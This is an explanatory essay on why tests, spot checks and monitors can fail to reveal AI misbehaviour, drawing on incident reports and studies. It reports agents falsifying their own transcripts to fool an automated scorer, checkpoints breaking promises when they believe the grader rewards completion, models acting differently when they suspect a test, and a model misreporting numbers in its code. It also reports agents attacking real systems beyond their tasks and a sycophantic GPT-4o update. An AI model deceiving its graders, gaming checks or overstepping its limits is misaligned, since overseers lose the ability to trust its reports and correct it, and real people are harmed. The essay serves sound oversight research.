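At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the investigators examined, or about 7%, showed an action or result that differed from what had happened. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print a different word. Every case they found was a small, obvious trial of the technique. They found no subtler falsification and no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier entries, though Wijk and colleagues could not rule out either.

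OpenAI chose the transcripts behind the 7% figure because the agents had used the message board or showed signs of taking part in the intrusion, so the figure cannot be generalized to the tens of thousands of others. Even so, false entries undermine any review that depends on reading a sample of records, since the reviewer may read an entry carefully and still be wrong about what happened.

According to the investigators, the agents meant to mislead the automated scorer, not people. Wherever the investigators found written reasoning about altering transcripts, the agent's aim was to pass a check it assumed the scorer would run. Agents also reasoned often about getting past automated security systems, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. The clearest exceptions involved outsiders. For example, one agent gave a harmful upload to Hugging Face an innocent-looking description.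 The agents showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, even though a scorer that read the whole transcript would have seen it. These findings are moderately reassuring about the agents' aims, but a false record can mislead a human reader just as well as a scorer.

The investigators' counts of messages and participants are fairly secure, but their conclusion about whom the agents meant to deceive is weaker because it rests on finding no strong examples in a search that an unreliable model carried out. The investigators had six days on site and could not run the internal research model themselves. OpenAI set the period they could cover, agreed the list of questions with them and could remove non-public information from the report, though they state that they noted any removal important to their conclusions. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they delegated most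 of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the incident. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them.

### An experiment on reward-seeking

The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for working out what its grader will score highly. That strategy helps on almost any task, so a model may learn it along with the skills its developers intended to teach. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this tendency reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

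Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may learn a single trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave exactly as its developers wish as long as it believes the grader rewards that. Observers therefore cannot tell it apart from a model that follows its developers until what the grader rewards differs from what the developers want.

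To create such a conflict, the researchers changed what models believed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the short account of the work, illustrates the method with a choice between two ways of writing a list in Python. One copy of a model trained on invented articles, memos and textbooks in which the grader rewarded the first way and another authority preferred the second. A second copy trained on documents that reversed the preferences. Each authority's side of the story ran to about 4,600 documents. The measure is then

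grader gap = (rate of the first way when the grader prefers it) − (rate of the first way when the other authority prefers it).

A gap near zero means the model gives the two authorities similar weight, and a large positive gap means it sides with the grader. The opposing authority is essential because a model that learns only that the grader likes a style may reasonably infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers used training documents because a model might disbelieve a preference stated in its instructions, or recognise it as a test. In one transcript they chose as an example, GPT-5.5 treated such a conflict as a test and sided with the users.

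They checked the method on models whose loyalties they already knew. They trained one version of an open model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified all three correctly. On three other sets of tasks, it did less well with the version trained to please users, which on average still leaned slightly towards the grader. Redwood Research also supplied two models that it had trained until they hacked their tests. The average gap was 86 percentage points in one, up from 33 in the original model, and 15 in the other, up from 2.

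The main experiment used four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They came from a run of OpenAI's o3 that trained capabilities without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, while their choices in conflicts between other authorities changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets, and results were mixed on the other two.

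The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could not finish the job without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
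|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and about 68 late in training. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time in the condition where leadership supposedly wanted the task finished at any cost, so its honesty there matched what it believed the grader rewarded rather than what it believed its developers wanted. The 87% rate was close to the checkpoint's rate before it had seen any of the documents, which suggests the documents did not create the dishonesty. Results were similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

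These results do not show how often deployed models seek reward. The checkpoints came from one training run of one model family, and they lacked the safety training that developers normally add before release. Most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues did not test some authorities that might matter, such as OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. Training on thousands of invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways. The growth between checkpoints is better evidence than the size of any single gap, because a bias in the documents would have affected early and late checkpoints alike.

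The experiment also leaves open which type of adversarial agent a reward-seeking model is. It may seek the grader's approval as an end in itself, which would mean the incentive has changed its aims, or it may seek approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Both types would produce the same gap while a grader is present, but they could behave very differently without one.

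When a developer penalises a model for misbehaving during safety training, the model may learn only that this grader punishes this act. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work by several of the same researchers, in which training against scheming carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

### Why tested behaviour is a proxy

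Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. A safety test measures behaviour under test conditions, M, but people care about behaviour in use, G. A well-designed test can stand in for use if the model cannot tell the two situations apart, but a model that can may behave differently because it is being tested.

Suppose that a model recognises a share r of tests, and mistakes a share f of real situations for tests. It misbehaves at rate a when it thinks it is in a test and at rate u when it thinks the situation is real. Then

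rate in tests = r·a + (1 − r)·u,

rate in use = f·a + (1 − f)·u,

and the rate in use exceeds the rate in tests by (r − f)(u − a). The difference disappears if the model cannot distinguish tests from use (r = f), and it also disappears if recognition does not affect behaviour (u = a). The table uses invented numbers.

| Tests recognised (r) | Real situations mistaken for tests (f) | Misbehaviour if it thinks it is a test (a) | Misbehaviour if it thinks it is real (u) | Rate in tests | Rate in use |
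|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0% | 1% | 10% | 1.4% | 10% |
| 96% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 96% | 90% | 1% | 10% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 96% | 0% | 10% | 1% | 9.6% | 1% |

The test misses most of the problem in the first row and greatly exaggerates it in the last. In the third row, the model almost always suspects it is being tested, so its behaviour in use stays close to its behaviour in tests for as long as the suspicion lasts.

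### Evidence that models recognise tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published its latest figures on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering this possibility is weaker than concluding it is true, and the figure does not show how often the model would have the same suspicion in ordinary use (f in the formula).

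Developers' own reports also suggest that models can recognise tests. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The article also reports results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running an agent. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Some of that improvement could come from the model recognising the test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report released with it, also found more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *GPT-6.2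 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests and adjust*, reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Most of these counts depend on what a model writes down, which is a proxy for what it has recognised, so a transcript with no mention of a test is weak evidence that the model did not suspect one. Højmark and colleagues report from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card that Anthropic also monitored the model's internal activity. It found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including ones where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned grading. Written reasoning may also become less informative. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40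 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over very long texts.

### Evidence that recognition changes behaviour

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) directly compares how agents behave in safety tests and in ordinary use. It covers long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable situations in ordinary use. This is the direction shown in the table's last row, and the opposite of what one would expect if the models were feigning good behaviour during tests.

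They then varied what they told the models about the test. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's true objective shifted its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a false objective shifted the rate in the other. The gap between results in tests and in actual use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the objective. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may push through a restriction that it would respect in actual use.

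The first of these results does not prove that recognition is harmless. Telling a model that it is in a test can affect only the cases where it had not already assumed this, and changes the rate of misbehaviour by (1 − r)(a − u). If r is 96%, the change is only 4% of the difference between a and u, which an experiment could easily miss. The false objectives are more informative because they produced large changes where the announcement alone did not.

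Another experiment did find an effect from a bare announcement. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a test with a planted opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative and has withdrawn the post's original title, which called the model paranoid.

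The post also reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a larger set of honeypots, against about 30% for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it exploited accidental weaknesses in the scoring of a public programming task, and some of its honeypot runs had looked honest only because it misreported the numbers in its own code. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a separate report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This decline is good news if it also holds for opportunities to cheat that nobody planted, which honeypots alone cannot establish.

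AISI adds that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. There is strong evidence that models recognise tests, and some, though mixed, evidence that they change their behaviour as a result. The effect varies with the model and with what the model takes the test to be measuring, so testers cannot apply a standard correction to their results.

### Mistaking reality for a test

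A model can also make the reverse error and treat a real situation as a test. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty configuration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

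Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. The testers shared the blame because they had given the models false information. But a model that gives too much weight to the word "simulation" is dangerous whenever someone uses it mistakenly or deceptively.

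In the formula, this is a case where f is above zero and a is larger than u. If a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 1% of the time otherwise, mistaking a fifth of real situations for tests raises its rate of misbehaviour in real use from 1% to 2.8%. Cybersecurity tests are especially prone to this because the task is to carry out an attack, so a model that believes it is being tested has reason to think that attacking is the right answer. In a test of restraint, a model with the same belief would have reason to hold back.

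AISI reported an incident of its own in August. It had given agents internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation to match the tools of a real attacker, and in a small number of runs the agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations. By October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened its internet access controls, started monitoring evaluations as they ran and reassessed how it designs them, and it was able to resume most of its testing.

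## How much can a spot check reveal?

If a reviewer reads a random sample of an AI system's outputs and finds nothing wrong, basic probability gives an upper limit on how often the system could still be failing. This limit is often higher than people expect, and calculating it relies on four assumptions, any of which can fail.

### The detection formula

Let p be the share of outputs that are failures. A randomly chosen output is sound with probability 1 − p, and if the checks are independent, all n of them are sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

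1 − (1 − p)^n.

Solving for n gives the number of checks a reviewer needs.

| Failure rate | Checks for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Small samples are good for exposing common failures but almost useless for finding rare ones. Someone who reads 50 outputs has a 39% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of outputs, and a 0.5% chance of seeing one that occurs in 1 in 10,000.

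The number of checks matters much more than the share of outputs they cover. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that lets customers check whether a cloud company trained or ran a model for them as agreed. AFTUNE divides the computation into blocks that the customer can have recomputed. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are corrupt, checking ten blocks at random gives about a 65% chance of catching at least one corrupt block. Ten blocks are 1% of the total, but ten checks would work almost as well on a million blocks if 10% were corrupt.

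### The rule of three

After n clean checks, the usual 95% upper limit on p is the failure rate at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three.

If 300 checks find no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. Any rate above 1% would have produced a clean sample less than one time in twenty, but this does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1%. At a million uses a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true rate could also be far lower, or zero, and the sample can't show which. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

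Drug regulators rely on the same rule when a suspected side effect has not appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding that a drug is safe because no adverse events were reported, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long.

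In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses the rule to work out when someone can stop checking an AI system's drafts. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if missed. If a draft has probability p of containing an error, the first minute of checking has about a p/5 chance of finding it, which would save 590 minutes. On average, that minute saves more time than it takes as long as p is above 1 in 118, or about 0.85%. To establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is lower than that, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. If a missed error wasted ten times as much time, they would have to check nearly 3,600.

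### Four assumptions

The upper limit on the failure rate assumes that the sample is random and the checks are independent. It applies only to the outputs from which the reviewer drew the sample. Suppose a system fails on one-fifth of requests in a language that makes up 5% of its traffic, for an overall failure rate of 1%. A reviewer who samples only the other languages will never find the problem, however many outputs they read. If failures affect whole conversations, 300 outputs from 30 conversations give only about as much information as 30 independent checks, and the limit is close to 10%.

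The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way when nobody is checking. If it can recognise a test, as some models can, the limit applies only to its behaviour under observation. Choosing the sample after the work is done avoids this problem. In AFTUNE, the cloud company sends the customer cryptographic fingerprints of its intermediate results before the customer chooses which blocks to recompute, so the company cannot be honest only where it expects a check. This approach is less suitable for dangerous behaviour, because a failure in real use may do harm before a reviewer finds it.

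The reviewer must also recognise the failures in the sample. If they notice only a share s of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean checks rises from 3/n to 3/(sn). A reviewer who misses half the failures can conclude only that the rate is below about 2% after 300 clean checks. If s is unknown, the sample gives no limit, and adding reviewers does not help if they all miss the same failures.

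Trust in the system can lower s. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When the instructions put the writer's error rate at a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, it let none through. The experiment used a single AI model with explicit costs for time and errors, so people might respond differently.

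Finally, the record must be true. A reviewer sees only what the log records, and agents in the ExploitGym incident falsified parts of their logs. If half of all failures leave a clean-looking record, the limit doubles, and reading more carefully does not lower it. If the reviewer also misses half of the failures that the log shows, 300 clean checks are consistent with a failure rate of 4%. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about crime. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, that is much better evidence that burglary is rare than the same answer from 10% of them, but only if they are telling the truth. AFTUNE relies less on the company's honesty by recomputing the chosen blocks inside hardware that the company cannot tamper with.

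### Random and targeted checks

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose spot checks on people instead of outputs. They worry that researchers are approving work they don't understand, now that AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies. Auditors would select a piece of research, such as a change to a training method, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team had filled the gaps in its understanding.

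They calculate that if 25% of contributions would fail such an audit, 17 random audits every three months would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. Seventeen audits are enough to detect a widespread loss of understanding, which is the main purpose of the proposal. But passing all 17 would be weak reassurance, because the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would still be 16%, and there could be about one contribution in six that nobody properly understands.

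For rarer failures, Bodkin and colleagues recommend looking for warning signs, such as code that people have hardly reviewed. They would still choose some audits at random to track trends, because a targeted sample does not give a failure rate. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had the same limitation because it targeted tasks that o3 often failed.

An auditor who knows where a fault must appear can detect much more with the same effort by checking there. Jin and colleagues consider a cloud company that replaces 10% of a customer's training data with harmful examples. In one configuration, checking 20% of all blocks at random would catch the replacement 35.9% of the time. Half as many checks, all on the blocks where data enters the model, would catch it 97.8% of the time. But those checks could miss a change to a later part of the model if the company left the data alone.

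### Adaptive audits

Auditors often don't know in advance where a system is weak, so they use each result to decide where to look next. This undermines ordinary significance tests. Someone who keeps testing and stops as soon as the result looks significant will eventually get a significant result by chance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* by treating the audit as a series of bets.

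Suppose that a system should be at least 80% accurate on every sizeable group of cases. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that a chosen group falls short. A bet designed for a true accuracy of 60% multiplies the stake by 0.4/0.2 = 2 after a wrong answer and by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 after a right one. If the accuracy is really 80%, the average multiplier is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1,

so the auditor cannot expect to make money, however they choose the cases and whenever they stop. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. If half the answers are wrong, the stake passes 20 after about 16 cases.

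Zhou and colleagues tested more flexible versions of this method, looking for weak groups that made up at least 5% of cases. In simulations with a weakness planted in chemistry questions, adaptive audits found it more often than sampling plans fixed in advance did. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with only 15 to 25 cases.

They also audited software that used a language model to extract information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The software agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the 83% the researchers required, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. The software would have passed a check based only on average agreement in a large random sample, whereas the adaptive audit came to concentrate on the weak categories.

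Finding a weak group proves that a system is unreliable there, but failing to find one may only mean that the auditor searched badly. In the simulations, audits that used the fixed plans often passed a system with a planted weakness. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing establishes reliability across all groups of the chosen size if the search is sure to find a weak group eventually and the auditor checks enough cases. A typical audit of 10 to 50 cases is unlikely to be large enough.

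### Passing once and passing every time

Even a correctly judged success shows only that the system succeeded on that occasion. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

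The researchers then estimated the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a group's four variants four times. If a model answered a variant correctly c times out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One wrong answer out of six gives 5/15, or 33%, although the model's accuracy on a single try is 83%. The group's score is the product of the four variants' results.

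The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged only 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. The last column below shows what the 16-answer score would be if errors occurred at random.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 | All 16 if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
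| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The actual scores are higher because errors cluster. Repeated errors on one question spoil only one group, while the same number scattered at random would spoil many. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed all six times, and the rest from questions it failed only sometimes. Repeating a question exposes only the intermittent failures. Among the top 12 models, most groups with any errors had them in just one of the four variants, so a reviewer who tried a single variant would often have missed the problem.

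Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, found that in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, rewording a question without changing its meaning altered whether the answer was correct more often than asking the same question again. Repeating one wording therefore makes a model look more reliable than it will be for users who phrase things in their own way. They also examined 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average accuracy across wordings. In 53% of these pairs, one model was more likely to succeed on at least one of five wordings and the other was more likely to succeed on all five, so the better choice depends on whether the user can retry.

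The exact figures in *Humanity's First Exam* do not apply to everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. They gave people one question from each group, which individuals answered correctly 90.8% of the time, and did not measure how consistent people are across variants.

A random sample of real requests includes ordinary variation in wording, so the rule of three still gives an upper bound on the failure rate for a single use. But many jobs take several steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. Finding no failures in 300 checks is consistent with a 1% failure rate, which, if it applied to each step, would spoil 18% of 20-step jobs (1 − 0.99^20).

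### Inspection as deterrence

Random inspection can also prevent misconduct that it would be unlikely to detect. A ticket inspector who checks 2% of passengers misses nearly all fare dodgers, but if the fine is 100 times the fare, dodging costs two fares on average and saves one. In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of punishment, deterrence depends on this expected fine, which is the probability of being caught multiplied by the penalty, so a 2% chance of a fine of 100 fares should deter as well as a 20% chance of a fine of 10 fares.

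The argument applies well to a cloud company. Jin and colleagues point out that the company has to decide whether to cheat before it knows which blocks the customer will check, and they argue that being caught once would destroy the customer's trust for good. Bodkin and colleagues also expect researchers who may be audited to try harder to understand their work, though they treat this as a secondary benefit.

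Spot checks can deter passengers from travelling without a ticket, but it is less clear that they can deter an AI system. Deterrence requires someone who anticipates a penalty and wants to avoid it. A fine on a company does not penalise its AI model. Developers can penalise a model during training by lowering its reward, but the training algorithm responds only to penalties it applies, whereas a passenger can fear a fine they have never paid.

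*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Becker's prediction on small language models in training. A reward model scored the answers. The researchers audited a random share, replacing the score with one from stronger reward models and subtracting a fine if the original was much too high. With the expected fine held constant, raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% made AI judges prefer the trained model's answers about 4 percentage points more often. Rare audits with large fines were barely better than no audits. For these language models, audit frequency mattered more than Becker's theory predicts.

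They also tried a targeted rule that audited any answer that one reward model rated much higher than another did. It was no more efficient per audit than random selection. Unlike random selection, the rule has a threshold that answers can stay under, and slightly more answers than expected fell just below it. The researchers call this a first sign that models learn to evade a predictable rule.

Telling a finished model about inspections can even make it less compliant. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation required environmentally certified suppliers for large purchases, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule without mentioning a penalty, ten of the twelve models obeyed it every time. When the instructions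 added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, the expected fine was smaller than the saving. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models still obeyed every time.

Under Becker's theory, adding a small fine should never reduce compliance. Okamoto and colleagues compare their result with a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. The AI models differed, so a developer cannot assume that either account applies to a new one.

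Penalties may also teach a model to hide misconduct instead of avoiding it. In a mathematical model in *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), penalising detected cheating led an agent to work honestly on tasks it could solve and cheat covertly on tasks it could not. A large enough reward for reporting that a task was impossible led the agent to report honestly instead. That result assumes the agent knows which tasks are impossible, which is often hard to tell in tests like ExploitGym.

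## Why do more checks against the same proxy not help?

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how often a system passes a check. If passing the check differs from doing well, the extra precision doesn't bring the estimate much closer to how well the system actually does.

### Sampling error and bias

Suppose that 80% of a system's outputs pass a check but only 55% are good. A reviewer who checks n random outputs will find a pass rate that differs from 80% by chance. The typical size of this sampling error is the standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2/n), which is 8 percentage points for 25 checks and 0.8 for 2,500. The 25-point gap between the pass rate and the share of good outputs is bias, and it doesn't depend on n. The two combine as

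mean squared error = bias² + (standard error)²,

where the left-hand side is the average squared distance between the reviewer's estimate and the true share of good outputs. Its square root is the typical total error.

| Checks | Standard error (points) | Bias (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.0 | 25 | 26.2 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 25 | 25.3 |
| 2,500 | 0.8 | 25 | 25.0 |

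Running a hundred times as many checks reduces the total error by only 1.2 points. A reviewer who could always tell whether an output was good would be as accurate after reading four outputs, with a typical error of 24.9 points.

The extra checks can also make the reviewer more confident in a wrong answer. After 25 checks, the usual 95% confidence interval is wide enough to include the true figure of 55% about one time in five. After 2,500 checks, it runs from roughly 78% to 82% and almost never includes 55%.

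More checks do help in comparing two systems if the bias is the same for both, because it cancels out. But training a system against the check can change the bias. Suppose training raises the pass rate from 80% to 85% while the share of good outputs falls from 55% to 50%, as can happen when developers optimise too hard against a reward model. The worse version will look better about two-thirds of the time with 25 checks of each version, and almost every time with 2,500.

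Developers can subtract a bias once they have measured it. HealthBench, a set of medical tests, can reward long answers because they have more chances to meet the marking criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for that August's ChatGPT update, therefore adjusts the scores for length, though this does not correct any other bias. On the professional version of the test, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 56.6 to 54.0. To estimate the penalty, OpenAI had to run several models at different length settings, because collecting more answers at the usual settings would not have been enough.

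### Failures that a check cannot recognise

Bias also limits the search for rare failures. With a failure rate of p, a check that recognises only a share s of failures lowers the chance of finding at least one in n checks from 1 − (1 − p)^n to

1 − (1 − sp)^n.

The table shows this chance when 5% of outputs are failures.

| Share of failures the check recognises (s) | 100 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
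| 100% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 92.0% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Extra checks can make up for a low s, but not for an s of zero.

A check's average s can be well above zero even if the check never catches one kind of flaw. Suppose half of all bugs in a codebase are security flaws. An inattentive reviewer who misses any given bug half the time has an s of 50%. So does a reviewer who knows nothing about security and catches every ordinary bug but no security flaws. Adding a second, equally inattentive reviewer who works independently of the first would raise the share of bugs caught to 75%. In the other case, adding a second reviewer who also knows nothing about security would leave it at 50%.

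### When checkers agree

The second pair of reviewers make the same mistakes, so their errors are correlated. Suppose that n checkers each estimate the same quantity, that each checker's error has variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The average of m independent checkers would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent checkers that the group is worth:

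m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten checkers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones.

| Correlation between errors (r) | Worth of 10 checkers | Worth of 100 checkers | Limit for any number (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Checkers' errors have a correlation of 0.5 if, for example, half of each checker's error variance comes from a mistake they all share and half from separate mistakes. Averaging removes the separate mistakes but leaves the shared one, which biases the group's result.

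Agreement among checkers can be misleading when they share errors. Suppose each checker's mark is typically off by 10 points. If ten checkers' errors are independent, their marks will have a spread of about 10 points, and their average will have a standard error of 3.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the shared part moves all the marks in the same direction, so the spread is only about 7.1 points. Someone who assumed independence would calculate a standard error of 2.2 from that spread, but the true figure is 7.4. A higher correlation makes the checkers agree more closely but makes their average less accurate.

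Different judges can also make the same error because they use the same rubric, as the panel of three models did in the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. A fourth judge with that rubric would probably also have voted for the trained model's medical answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had several kinds of evidence when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, but it had to withdraw the update within days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in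 GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

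A made-up example shows how changing the weights could have this effect. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score on the main signal by 2 points and raises its score from users by 3. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, flattery changes the reward by 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 3 = −1, so training discourages it. With equal weights, the change is +0.5, so training encourages it.

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before the release.

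| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff using the model and judging how it behaved | No explicit warning of sycophancy, but some concern about tone and style, and a feeling among some testers that the behaviour was slightly off |
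| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one among real users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it |

None of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company had to choose between favourable measurements and what it called the "subjective flags" of its testers. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

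The A/B test was weak evidence against the testers' concern because it shared a source of error with the training. Training had rewarded the model partly for thumbs-up ratings, and the test counted thumbs-up ratings too. A good result showed that users liked the answers in the moment, but it didn't show whether the answers were good for them. Testing a hundred times as many users on the same measures would have cut the sampling error to a tenth but left the bias towards agreeable answers unchanged.

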